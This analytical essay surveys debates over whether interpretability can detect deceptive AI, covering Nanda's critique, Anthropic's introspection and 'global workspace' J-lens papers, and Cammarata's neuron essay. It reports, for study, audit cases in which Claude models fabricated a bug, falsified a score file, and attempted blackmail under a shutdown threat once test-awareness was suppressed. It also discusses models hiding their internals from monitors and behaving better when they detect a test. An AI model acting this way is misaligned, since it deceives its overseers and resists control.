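Nanda (2025) replied in a personal capacity on 4 May 2025 with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He first presented the post as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, and gave Amodei's essay as a source of that claim. He later added a note apologising and saying that, on closer reading, Amodei had not explicitly gone that far. Nanda, an expert in the field, had taken a stronger claim from the essay than it contained, even though Amodei had written in a footnote that he did not mean to imply interpretability was the only way to reduce risk.

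Nanda still opposed the argument that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. He thinks this argument applies a stricter standard to behavioural tests than to interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against. A model may contain some tidy mechanisms and a vast number of messy rules of thumb. Nanda guesses that deception would be among the tidy mechanisms but can't be sure. A clever model might also learn to arrange its internals so that the tools can't read them.

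The hardest problem is showing that a model isn't deceptive. Finding signs of deception would be informative, but Nanda writes that failing to find them "tells us little", since researchers may have looked in the wrong place. One commenter under *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested a solution. If researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only the part they understood and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. Another commenter replied that, as far as he knew, no explanation had accounted for more than about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it was about. Nanda added that the parts researchers think they understand could still carry information they haven't noticed.

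Nanda and Amodei contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he is talking about superintelligence and current research methods. Amodei gives no figure for "reliably", and "most model problems" could mean 60 per cent. A scan that caught four problems in five would meet Amodei's goal and fall far short of Nanda's standard. Nanda also hedges his forecast, saying that he is not that confident in it and can't predict what would happen if thousands of AI systems took up interpretability research.

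He still wants companies to use these methods as one layer of defence among several. A method that is no more accurate than the others is still useful if it fails in different cases. A probe takes almost no compute to run, so it can act as a first alarm that triggers slower checks that need more compute. Researchers can also change a model's activations to suppress its recognition that it is being tested, which makes ordinary tests more informative. And they can use interpretability to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, then confirm them by other means.

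Nanda says he used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and even the only one. He once listed twenty ways the field might help, most of which Charbel-Raphaël rejected in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The summary of his later interview with Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast described the most ambitious vision he had held as "probably dead". He told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", a technique he called really boring.

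Nanda compared interpretability with behavioural methods. In published experiments, researchers can often get a model to reveal a hidden goal just by asking in the right way. The best objection in the comments came from a reader who pointed out that companies train their commercial models much harder to sound friendly, so what those models say about themselves may be less trustworthy than what happens inside them. Several other commenters doubted that developers would be able to keep reading models' written reasoning, which Nanda had called a more promising safeguard for early powerful systems.

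### The case against looking for mechanisms

Eleven days after Nanda's post, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that the field should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to find the neurons and circuits behind a behaviour, and plan on the assumption that it will fail. They begin with complexity, noting that meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the air and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. Drivers often can't say why they picked one parking space over the next. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect a network's decisions to break down into steps a person could follow.

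They also argue that any explanation of an advanced model short enough to be useful must leave a great deal out. The model's weights take up terabytes, and a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could have built a far smaller model. A short explanation mostly leaves out the unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

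*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a response to Charbel-Raphaël's earlier post, answers both points well. Engineers can work out whether a bridge will stand without tracking the crystals in its steel, because the small-scale details affect the large-scale behaviour only through a few measurable quantities. Networks may be layered in the same way. Deception would then be a large-scale behaviour, only a couple of such behaviours would be active at each token, and checking every token for deception might take little computation. The post calls this a "plausible myth" and gives none of its stories better than even odds. It also grants that very powerful AI will probably arrive before researchers have even crude tools for tracking deception.

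The reply is a good answer to the claim that a useful explanation is impossible. It is a weaker answer to the point about unusual cases, because a quick check that works on typical deception could still miss a rare kind. That is a serious problem for a scan meant to certify a model as safe, but much less of one for an investigator who already has a strange episode to explain.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record, calling the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Besides the results on BERT and SAEs, they cite a 2020 paper showing that saliency maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random values. They also cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to do a particular task, but the explanation held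 up less well when they slightly changed the task's format.

That is too strong, partly because of the alternative Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. In representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop, researchers look for patterns across many neurons that go with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. This is also an attempt to explain and change a network's behaviour through its internal workings. The probe that beat SAEs in DeepMind's test also worked on whole patterns of activations. The record is therefore much stronger evidence against breaking a network into small parts than against looking inside it. Hendrycks and Hiscott come close to agreeing when they point out that a real MRI scan shows blood flow in regions of the brain and cannot follow a thought from neuron to neuron. On their reading, "MRI for AI" describes their programme better than Anthropic's.

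One reader replied with results from a small Llama model trained further on Marcus Aurelius. For 13 of the 15 features he examined, removing the feature by itself made almost no difference. But three of the five groups of features that tended to fire together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. This is one unreviewed comment about one model, but it suggests that the two approaches are not clearly separate.

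### Potts and the flattering chatbot

In August 2025 Potts took a position between these. He wrote for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised, so his readers were mostly people who believed in the field. He answered the argument from complexity by saying that engineers built these networks and can measure everything in them, while biologists study far less convenient systems and aren't discouraged. He also argued that interpretability had produced useful results. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining an image classifier to find a better one. Researchers later discovered induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and this discovery helped others design a different kind of language model.

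Potts found the criticism about safety hardest to answer. His example was from April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour. OpenAI traced the causes through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit or got a warning from the model's activations. Potts wrote that if interpretability had played a meaningful part, he would have been convinced that it and safety belonged together.

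Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* draws the opposite lesson from the same episode. OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem, which came to light only when users complained. Goodfire, which sells interpretability, concludes that developers need to see what they are changing inside a model. The two accounts can both be true, since behavioural testing failed and nobody has shown that an internal method would have done better. Almost a year earlier, Anthropic's researchers had reported a feature for sycophantic praise in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they hadn't tested whether it could serve as a warning, and GPT-4o was another company's model.

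Potts also defines interpretability differently in the two halves of his argument. When he credits it with better models, he includes informal analysis of how networks learn and behave. But when he discusses GPT-4o, he says informal analysis found the causes and doesn't count that as a success for the field. Including informal analysis in both cases would give him a safety success, while excluding it from both would shorten his list of improved models.

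Later cases are a partial answer to him. Nanda opened his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that work, changing the model's activations did matter, because it showed that a clean test result was partly misleading. But it served to correct a test, and the researchers still judged the model by its behavior.

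A smaller study in Anthropic's November 2025 research notes explains a behaviour more fully. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm. They traced the effect to a single refusal feature that drew the model's attention away from the right answer. Turning that feature down raised accuracy to 93 per cent. This is the kind of causal evidence critics ask for, but it is hardly a safety success, since the change makes the model more likely to answer correctly when the user seems to intend harm.

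Companies still seem to rely mainly on behaviour, as Potts said he would if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risk. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, written after the release of GPT-6.2, describes studying behaviour through fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI also reports that models which think a lot about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So knowing about a test doesn't always make a model look better than it is, though it apparently did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

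### What Anthropic's team works on now

Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) reported that Anthropic's team had moved over the previous year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. It now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with some basic science. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier.

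Lindsey's reasons support part of what Amodei wrote in 2025. Developers could learn a lot by reading a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's. These changes weaken the safeguard Nanda preferred in 2025, as some of his commenters had expected. They make a working method for reading a model's internals more valuable, but they aren't evidence that such a method works.

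In one footnote to his 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that nobody had seen dangerous behaviour emerge naturally, and in another that interpretability was the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence. Lindsey now reports that Claude and other systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. In his account, investigators used interpretability afterwards to investigate what the model was thinking when it acted. Amodei had meant evidence of a general intention to deceive and gain power, so his prediction could still come true. But these investigations started from a known incident, and a scan that finds most problems in advance would have to work without one.

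The team's present work therefore serves the 2027 goal in part. Detecting unspoken misbehaviour was always central to that goal, and "diagnose" is a fair word for finding the causes of an incident. But the team's approach has changed. The essay's evidence came mostly from mapping features and circuits, which is no longer the team's main focus. The dates don't fit the goal well either, since research that takes 6 to 18 months from December 2026 will produce results between June 2027 and June 2028.

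Amodei's footnote about spoiling the scan has also become more relevant, because Lindsey wants to catch misaligned behaviour during training. Each time developers adjust the training in response to what they see inside the model, the internal check becomes a little less independent of the training, and that independence was supposed to make it better than a behavioural check.

### Correcting a promise

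Caveats can limit claims about what researchers have measured, but Amodei's goal for 2027 doesn't rest on a measurement, so researchers who doubt it can only offer a competing forecast, as Nanda did. Nanda posted his on a forum whose readers already follow AI safety and noted that he wasn't speaking for his employer, while Amodei was addressing governments and the heads of rival companies.

Amodei also had access to the caveats. Lindsey and another Anthropic researcher, Joshua Batson, co-wrote, with Sharkey and others, a long review of the field's unsolved problems published three months before the essay. Chris Olah, who started Anthropic's interpretability work, gave feedback on a draft. One of Nanda's commenters recalled that Anthropic had publicly favoured a mixture of safety methods since 2023. The essay itself mentions many of the caveats, including the small number of circuits, the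 missing features and the gap before practical use. Amodei had read the warnings and made the bet anyway, so another paragraph on limitations would probably not have changed it.

Some outsiders did hear the researchers' doubts. In 2026 the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* told general readers that attempts at AI lie detection had mostly failed to beat simpler methods. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary from October 2026, still describes a hypothetical near-perfect "brain scan" running constantly on every deployed model, but it also says the field is very far from that and quotes Olah's warning that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

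Amodei himself has made the clearest change in what governments hear. In 2025 he doubted that even companies in democratic countries could slow down to deal with risks. By September 2026 he was asking them to do so in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because work on preventing the risks needed time to keep up. In November he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that keeping control of a model depends on careful training, on how well developers can look inside it, and on whether they are willing or required to hold it back. A minister who reads that will expect less from interpretability than one who read the 2025 essay, and Amodei can reach ministers in a way Nanda and Lindsey can't.

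## Anthropic's papers on introspection and a "global workspace"

Two later papers from Anthropic's interpretability team make claims that, unlike Amodei's 2027 goal, other researchers can test by experiment, and some already have. Both describe language models in terms borrowed from the study of human minds and put caveats near the beginning.

### Planting a thought

Language models often describe their own thoughts, and they may be making these descriptions up. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first released by Anthropic in October 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested this by creating cases where he knew the right answer. He chose 50 random words and recorded a model's activations on requests such as "Tell me about dust". For each word, he subtracted the average activations for other words to get a vector for that concept. He then told the model that he could inject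 thoughts into its network and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials, he added the vector to its activations from just before the question through the end of the answer.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. At the most effective layer and strength, they noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. A success counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer by reading its own output. In one failure, with "ocean" injected, a model replied that it detected nothing and that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In 100 trials without an injection, none of the commercial models claimed to notice one.

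Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent" in the abstract and lists five caveats in the introduction: failures are the norm, the mechanism may be shallow and narrow, the model may invent the details it adds, the set-up is unnatural, and the ability may not have the philosophical significance that introspection has in people. A less prominent caveat is in the section on definitions, where Lindsey requires that the model internally register that it is having a thought but says he has only indirect evidence of this. By his own definition, the title claims more than he showed directly.

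Later researchers looked for simpler explanations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that at some layers an injection just makes models more inclined to answer yes. Lindsey had tested for this by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions and found no such effect. At other layers the models did detect that something was wrong, but their guesses were conceptually unrelated to the injected concept. When the researchers stopped injecting before the model answered, it named the right concept far less often. Lindsey's injections continued throughout the answer, so they may simply have pushed the model towards the word.

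*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives Lindsey more support. It finds that the injected concept activates features in the next few layers, and that these features suppress later ones that otherwise produce the default "No". The paper argues that a general bias towards answering yes can't easily explain this, though it too warns that the experiment is highly artificial.

Both follow-ups leave intact Lindsey's finding that a model can detect an anomaly, and cast doubt mainly on whether it can tell what the anomaly is. He had suspected something similar. When he injected vectors with no known meaning, the models sometimes claimed to notice particular words, such as "Pennsylvania", and he thought they were probably making them up. His caveats therefore covered most of what the later work found.

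### How the Jacobian lens works

In July 2026 the team made a bigger claim. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), Claude has a small set of internal patterns that it can report and reason with, while most of its processing goes on without them. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of human consciousness in which many specialised parts of the brain work separately and unconsciously, and a person becomes aware of something when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them.

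The team found the patterns with a new tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Unlike an SAE, it needs no dictionary to train or label, because each of its directions belongs to a token in the model's vocabulary. It works in four steps:

1. Take the residual stream at some layer ℓ and some position in a text, written h_ℓ, and imagine nudging it slightly.
2. Calculate how the nudge would change the residual stream in the final layer, at that position and at every later one. A table of such rates of change is called a Jacobian.
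3. Average these tables over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. The result is a single table for each layer, J_ℓ.
4. To read an activation, multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own last step, which uses a matrix W_U to turn final-layer activations into a score for every token.

As a formula, this is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the list are the ones that this activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later on.

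In one text, a nudge might make "spider" more likely for reasons peculiar to that text. Averaging over 1,000 unrelated texts mostly cancels out these text-specific effects and leaves a pattern that generally makes the model more likely to output "spider".

The logit lens, an older tool, leaves out J_ℓ and so assumes that every layer represents things in the same way as the final layer. This works well in late layers and badly in early ones. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the paper, shows the difference on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

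Gurnee's team defines the J-space as the set of patterns that a few J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, can form together. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. In roughly the first third of the network, the lists of words are mostly noise.

### From spider to ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the J-lens lists it in the middle layers. That list looks convincing to anyone who already knows the answer, so the researchers also intervened. When they swapped the amounts of the activation that lay along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest unchanged, the model answered "6".

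Swapping the "spider" and "ant" directions took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the "8" and "6" directions, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. If the animal swap changed the answer directly, because the "spider" direction contains a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6", both swaps should start to work at the same depth. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

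Other swaps had more selective effects. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently uses the language of the passage in both tasks, but only naming an author depends on the J-space.

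To find out what the J-space does more generally, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, to disrupt its reasoning and not its speech. The heaviest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model remained almost as good at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. The intervention harmed its performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its working, perhaps because it could then keep the intermediate steps in the text.

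### The paper and the company's post

The title says that these representations "form a global workspace". Gurnee and colleagues are more careful in the introduction, where they write that the J-lens captures the workspace only approximately, that they don't claim language models have everything the theory ascribes to the brain, and that they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Putting these caveats in the introduction is an improvement on the 2024 paper about Claude 3 Sonnet, where the largest caveat came near the end.

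In the limitations section, the researchers also write that the lens can name only concepts that fit into one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who haven't measured how often this happens. They don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space, and they can't predict whether the model will need the J-space for a new task. They "do not feel comfortable" claiming that monitoring the J-space would be enough for safety. A model might become so practised at a kind of misbehaviour that it no longer uses the J-space for it, just as it doesn't when writing Spanish.

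Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), is just as careful about consciousness. It says early on that none of the results show whether Claude feels anything, and later discusses the question at length. It also calls the lens imperfect. It leaves out more of the qualifications about the experiments.

| Subject | Company post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping "France" for "China" | Four answers change, to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan | Over 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength |
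| Removing the J-space | "deleting the J-space entirely" | Removing the ten most active directions at each position, in some layers |
| Recalling simple facts | Does not involve the J-space | Multiple-choice questions unaffected, but trivia scores well below Haiku 4.5's |
| "Damn" appearing when Claude thinks of something it was told not to | "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse" | A speculative reading, since the instruction alone might produce the word |
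| Blackmail after removing signs of a test | "some of the time" | 13 of 180 runs |

Each of these simplifications is defensible. For example, swaps between countries did work better than the others, and trivia questions can take more than one step. But nearly all the simplifications make the result look cleaner than it was.

The post also simplifies a new version of Lindsey's introspection test. Anthropic writes that it told Claude a thought might have been injected, asked what, if anything, it noticed, and got the answer "lightning". In the paper, the researchers describe starting Claude's reply for it with a claim that it had detected a thought, and they seem to have kept that opening in the injection trials. If so, they tested only whether Claude could name the thought, because the opening already said it had detected one. The researchers did fix a weakness in the old version by injecting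 the concept only while Claude read the question. Claude still named it in most trials, which is evidence against the view that models always guess.

### Critics by invitation

Anthropic invited three outside commentaries and published them with the paper as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic didn't use this form of hedging for the Sonnet paper. Outside commentators may notice problems that the researchers missed, and they have less reason to soften their criticism.

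Some of the doubts also improved the paper. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey in May and June 2026. They said that information enters the brain's workspace suddenly and completely, which they call ignition, and that the draft hadn't shown this. The final paper includes an experiment with blends of two country names. In the early layers the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the network they settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache also thought 25 concepts was a lot to hold at once, since most estimates for people are three or four. New tests with lists of unrelated words suggested a limit of about six, with only one or two in any single layer.

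Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They think the J-space meets their first criterion for machine consciousness, that information is globally available, and shows early signs of meeting the second, that the system monitors itself. They note that Claude lacks, among other things, a body, lasting memories of events and self-sustaining brain activity. But they expect the puzzle of subjective experience to dissolve once scientists can explain how the brain processes conscious information. These invited experts go further than Anthropic does on consciousness, but they are hardly neutral, since the result supports their own theory. Dehaene also acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.8 helped with the first draft.

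They also left out one of the paper's caveats. They had suggested looking for signs that Claude monitors its own errors, and they cite as something similar the word "damn", which appeared after Claude failed to suppress a thought. Gurnee and colleagues had written that they hadn't shown that the failure caused the word to appear. Two leading neuroscientists in direct contact with the team left this out, so a journalist could easily do the same.

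Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long study whether AI systems could be conscious or matter morally, most of them at the non-profit Eleos AI Research. They point out that "global workspace" can cover claims of very different strength:

- **A privileged set.** Some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning. The four think the paper supports this strongly.
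- **A privileged stream.** These representations form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what it affects. They see signs of this but aren't convinced.
- **A workspace as the theory describes it.** The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts the same information to all of them. Gurnee's team says that it has no evidence of clearly separate modules.

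Butlin and his co-authors don't object to the name, and they call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from this kind of research so far. But they remain "highly uncertain" whether the models experience anything.

Nanda instead divides the paper into four claims. He accepts the scientific claim, that the model stores intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and the methodological claim, that the J-lens reads this memory better than the logit lens does. He is partly persuaded of the pragmatic claim, that the J-lens is useful for work such as alignment audits. He expects it to suggest explanations that an investigator hadn't considered, but also to miss things and raise many false alarms. He wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, though he says the same of nearly every interpretability method. The philosophical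 claim, that the memory is analogous to a global workspace, is the only one of the four in the paper's title. Nanda finds it the least interesting and gives no strong opinion on it.

Nanda and two of his students tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open Chinese model. He says in his summary that they replicated the core claims, but the detailed results are mixed. Swapping the word that the model was about to report had a weak effect in the right direction. Tests involving several languages and spelling mistakes worked, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to a mistake of theirs or to the weaker model. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, so these tests gave no good evidence that Qwen was using the intermediate step.

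Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs like France and Paris that are closely related inside the network. He may well be right, but his own replication gives Anthropic's paper the least support on the swaps in multi-step reasoning, which he had found the most compelling part. His summary is more confident than his results justify, and critics often make the same complaint about interpretability papers.

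### Thirteen attempts at blackmail

The paper's safety section includes four cases from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some code, inserted a fake one and presented it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" as the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote "add", before its text mentioned any deception. In another, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false numbers.

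Anthropic presents the edited scores as an example of "catching a model in the act of fabricating data". But the edit was visible in the transcript, and Gurnee and colleagues don't say that anyone found it with the lens. The lens adds a clue about intent, since a model that had made an honest mistake would be less likely to have "manipulation" among its unspoken words. Nanda didn't consider these cases strong evidence of practical usefulness.

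Nanda was very impressed by a different case. An automated auditor had given Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team, and Claude's reply ignored them. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model read the results, so it had apparently taken them for an attack. Nanda says he wouldn't have thought of that explanation on first reading.

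He also discusses the team's appendix comparing the J-lens with other tools. Automated auditors using the J-lens did moderately better than those using SAEs in some settings, but much worse at explaining reward hacking and unexpected switches of language. Nanda isn't confident that the answers used for scoring were correct, and he notes that the team isn't either.

The blackmail experiment got more prominence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that learns that an executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, 30 for each of six versions of the prompt. As it read the emails, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional", as if the model had recognised a test. The researchers removed the directions for 28 such tokens, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "mock", and ran the prompts again.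 The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs, or about 7 per cent.

The post reports that the model "now did threaten blackmail some of the time", and says this suggests that its earlier good behaviour may have depended partly on knowing about the test. "Suggests", "may" and "partly" are proper hedges. But the post gives no figure, and a reader could easily take "some of the time" to mean half. It also omits that the model still refused in the large majority of runs, reasoning that blackmail is wrong in any situation. The paper reports both facts and concludes that awareness of the test is one cause of the good behaviour among others.

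Nanda questions what the intervention did. The J-lens picks out directions that make the model output particular words, so removing the direction for "fake" may mostly stop the model from writing "fake". Sonnet 4.5 reasons in writing before it acts, and that writing affects what it does next. It will probably behave well after writing that the situation is clearly a test of its ethics, but it may behave differently if it can't write that, even if its internal representation of the situation hasn't changed. The experiment would then show that stating the suspicion affects behavior, which is less striking than showing that unstated recognition of a test suppresses a hidden tendency to misbehave.

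Nanda still expects that part of the effect is real, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even when it didn't mention a test. The published figures allow a rough check. The model didn't mention a test in 29 per cent of the unmodified runs, or about 52. If not mentioning a test were enough to produce blackmail 7 per cent of the time, about four of those runs should have included it, and the chance of seeing none would be around 2 per cent. This assumes the runs were alike, which they probably weren't, since the model may have had some other reason to refuse when it didn't mention a test. A better control would prevent the model from writing the 28 tokens without changing its activations, and then count the blackmail attempts.

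The caveats in the post and the paper are about how much of the good behaviour the test explains. Neither mentions, in describing the experiment, that the intervention might have worked by suppressing words. Google DeepMind's team had raised a similar worry about the earlier experiment on test awareness in Sonnet 4.5.

The most direct evidence of usefulness is a training method based on the same idea. The team trained Haiku 4.5 only on what it would say if somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. They then gave the model 27 transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug, and asked for a progress report without any interruption. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. The score rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed the J-lens directions for words about ethics and reflection. They compared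 the trained model with the same model before training, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary honesty training would have worked as well.

### Hoel's objections

Erik Hoel, who works on theories of consciousness, responded much more harshly in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He objects to the name "global workspace", which neuroscientists had used for something that connects separate modules through signals that loop back on themselves. Language models have neither separate modules nor looping signals, so they have no global workspace by that definition. Hoel argues that Anthropic dropped the requirements that models can't meet and kept those that naturally accompany the ability to report something.

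He credits the team with admitting the differences, which appear in the paper's introduction, the company's post and the commentaries, but not in the titles. Dehaene and Naccache's willingness to accept the comparison lends it some support, but the Eleos group's list shows how much of the theory remains unproven for Claude even if everything in the paper is right.

Hoel's more technical objection is that the method guarantees much of the result. The J-lens measures how much a small change inside the network shifts the output, which is close to a definition of reportability. Information that strongly affects the output will naturally turn up in the model's reports, and later layers will use it. Gurnee and colleagues concede part of this, writing that one should expect some link with what the model says because of how the lens is constructed. The Eleos group comes close to agreeing with Hoel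 about broadcasting, since they would expect a method that selects directions for their influence on the output to find directions that also have large effects inside the network.

The experiment with the Spanish passage is harder to explain this way. If the J-lens merely found directions that strongly affect the output, swapping "Spanish" for "French" should have changed the continuation of the passage as well as the choice of author, but it changed only the author. Hoel asks how reportability could fail to involve reasoning, but the Eleos group thinks nobody could have predicted the J-lens directions' combination of effects. Nanda, who has no interest in defending the workspace theory, could find no good alternative explanation for several of the other swaps. The objection therefore weakens the evidence for broadcasting but leaves the finding about intermediate steps in reasoning mostly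 intact. Hoel suggests that the J-space could just as well be called an "inner monologue". That name would fit nearly all the same experiments and attract far less attention from people interested in consciousness.

His next complaint is about attention. He thinks that being coy about AI consciousness helps a company recruit talented people and encourages customers to form attachments to its product. No experiment in the paper bears on Anthropic's motives, and the company plainly states that it hasn't shown that Claude can have experiences. But it also writes about Claude's "mind" and "thoughts" throughout the post, and says that Claude's internal organisation is "reminiscent of our own minds". A week later, *J-Space* opened with a joke that, according to the headlines, Anthropic had found consciousness, and spent much of the article explaining that it hadn't. Its author evidently expected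 readers to have already drawn the conclusion that Anthropic had disclaimed.

Hoel also doubts that the paper will ever go through peer review, and says it is too long for a critic to answer all of it in time. Casper made a similar complaint about peer review in 2024. Anthropic did considerably more this time, publishing signed criticism, adding experiments that its critics had asked for, and releasing code that outsiders have used on other models. But it chose the critics, and none of them could hold up publication. Its post gives their credentials but mentions none of their doubts. A referee who shared Nanda's worry about the blackmail experiment could have asked for the missing control before the paper came out. Instead, Anthropic published the result and the doubt in separate documents, and a reader has to open both to learn that the experiment is disputed.

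## Goodfire's 2026 essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On 15 October 2026 Goodfire published Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 26,000-word text that he calls an "informal research essay and working hypothesis". Goodfire put a caveat beside the title, whereas Anthropic put its caveats about the global workspace in the introduction. The words "working hypothesis" appear twice before the essay's first paragraph. But the title states the hypothesis as a fact, and far more people will have read the title than opened the essay.

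Cammarata was arguing against his own earlier work. In 2020 he, Chris Olah and others wrote *Zoom In*, which popularized the best-known examples of superposition. In 2023 he started an OpenAI project that used a language model to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, mostly without success. He now thinks he misread the examples, and that neurons look far more orderly with better tools and newer models.

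### The cat-and-car neuron

The essay's main example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition network from 2014. It responds to cats, foxes and the fronts of cars, and has long been the standard example of a polysemantic neuron.

Researchers often study such neurons with feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts a picture until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. In *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, Gao (2026) describes the flaw Cammarata found in this method. The network's training images included so many cats and dogs that the program tended to add whiskers and fur whatever the neuron detected.

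Cammarata changed the program so that its pictures stayed closer to the way real images activate the neuron. He also looked at what lowers the activation. Pointed fox faces, flames and jets of water from a fireboat raised it, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it. He concluded that the neuron detects V shapes. He says this became obvious within seconds of asking what single thing the old pictures might have in common.

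People find common threads very easily, though. *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that fires for sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, all of which come from Italy. The example supports the idea, but it also shows that an ingenious reader can find a common thread in almost any list. In 2021, Bolukbasi's annotators found patterns in arbitrary directions about as often as in neurons.

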